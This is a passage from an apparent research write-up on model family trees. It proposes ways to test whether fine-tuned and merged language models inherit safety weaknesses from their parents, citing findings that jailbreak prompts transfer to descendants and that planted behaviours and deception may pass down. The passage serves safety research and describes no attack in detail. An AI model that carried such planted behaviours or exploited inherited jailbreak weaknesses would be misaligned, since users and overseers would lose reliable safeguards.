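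### What family trees can show about inheritance

Researchers could use family trees to test whether models with an unsafe parent are unsafe more often than models without one. There is already some evidence that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their parents. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that hostile prompts designed for a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models do. *LLM DNA* (2025) suggests that planted behaviours, weakness to jailbreaks and deception are "probably" passed down, but it infers this from family resemblance and does not measure those traits in parents and children.

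The largest study of model family trees, by Laufer and colleagues, compared models' descriptions, including their licences, languages and tasks, but didn't measure behaviour and left merges out of the comparison. Related models had more similar descriptions than random pairs did, but two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Developers tend to change models in the same direction, for example by narrowing a multilingual model to English. If models only inherited features and changed at random, each fine-tune should be closer to the parent than to the other fine-tune.

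Refusals could follow the same pattern. Two fine-tunes of a safe model might both refuse less because each lost some refusals in its own training. A researcher who tested only the fine-tunes could easily mistake this for inheritance. Testing their parent would show whether it was.

Documentation also gets thinner with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's documentation is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Declared parentage can also be missing or wrong, although tools such as Bin Adil and Aamir's can recover some of the actual parentage from the weights.

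Even a complete family tree would leave out the merges that people made, tested and never uploaded. To measure the effect of selection, researchers need to compare public merges with comparable unselected ones, which they could make themselves. If a public merge's recipe is known and its parents are still available, they could merge the same parents with random coefficients and run the same safety tests on the public merge and the new ones. Repeating this for many public merges would show whether people who chose merges for their scores also tended to choose less safe ones unintentionally.
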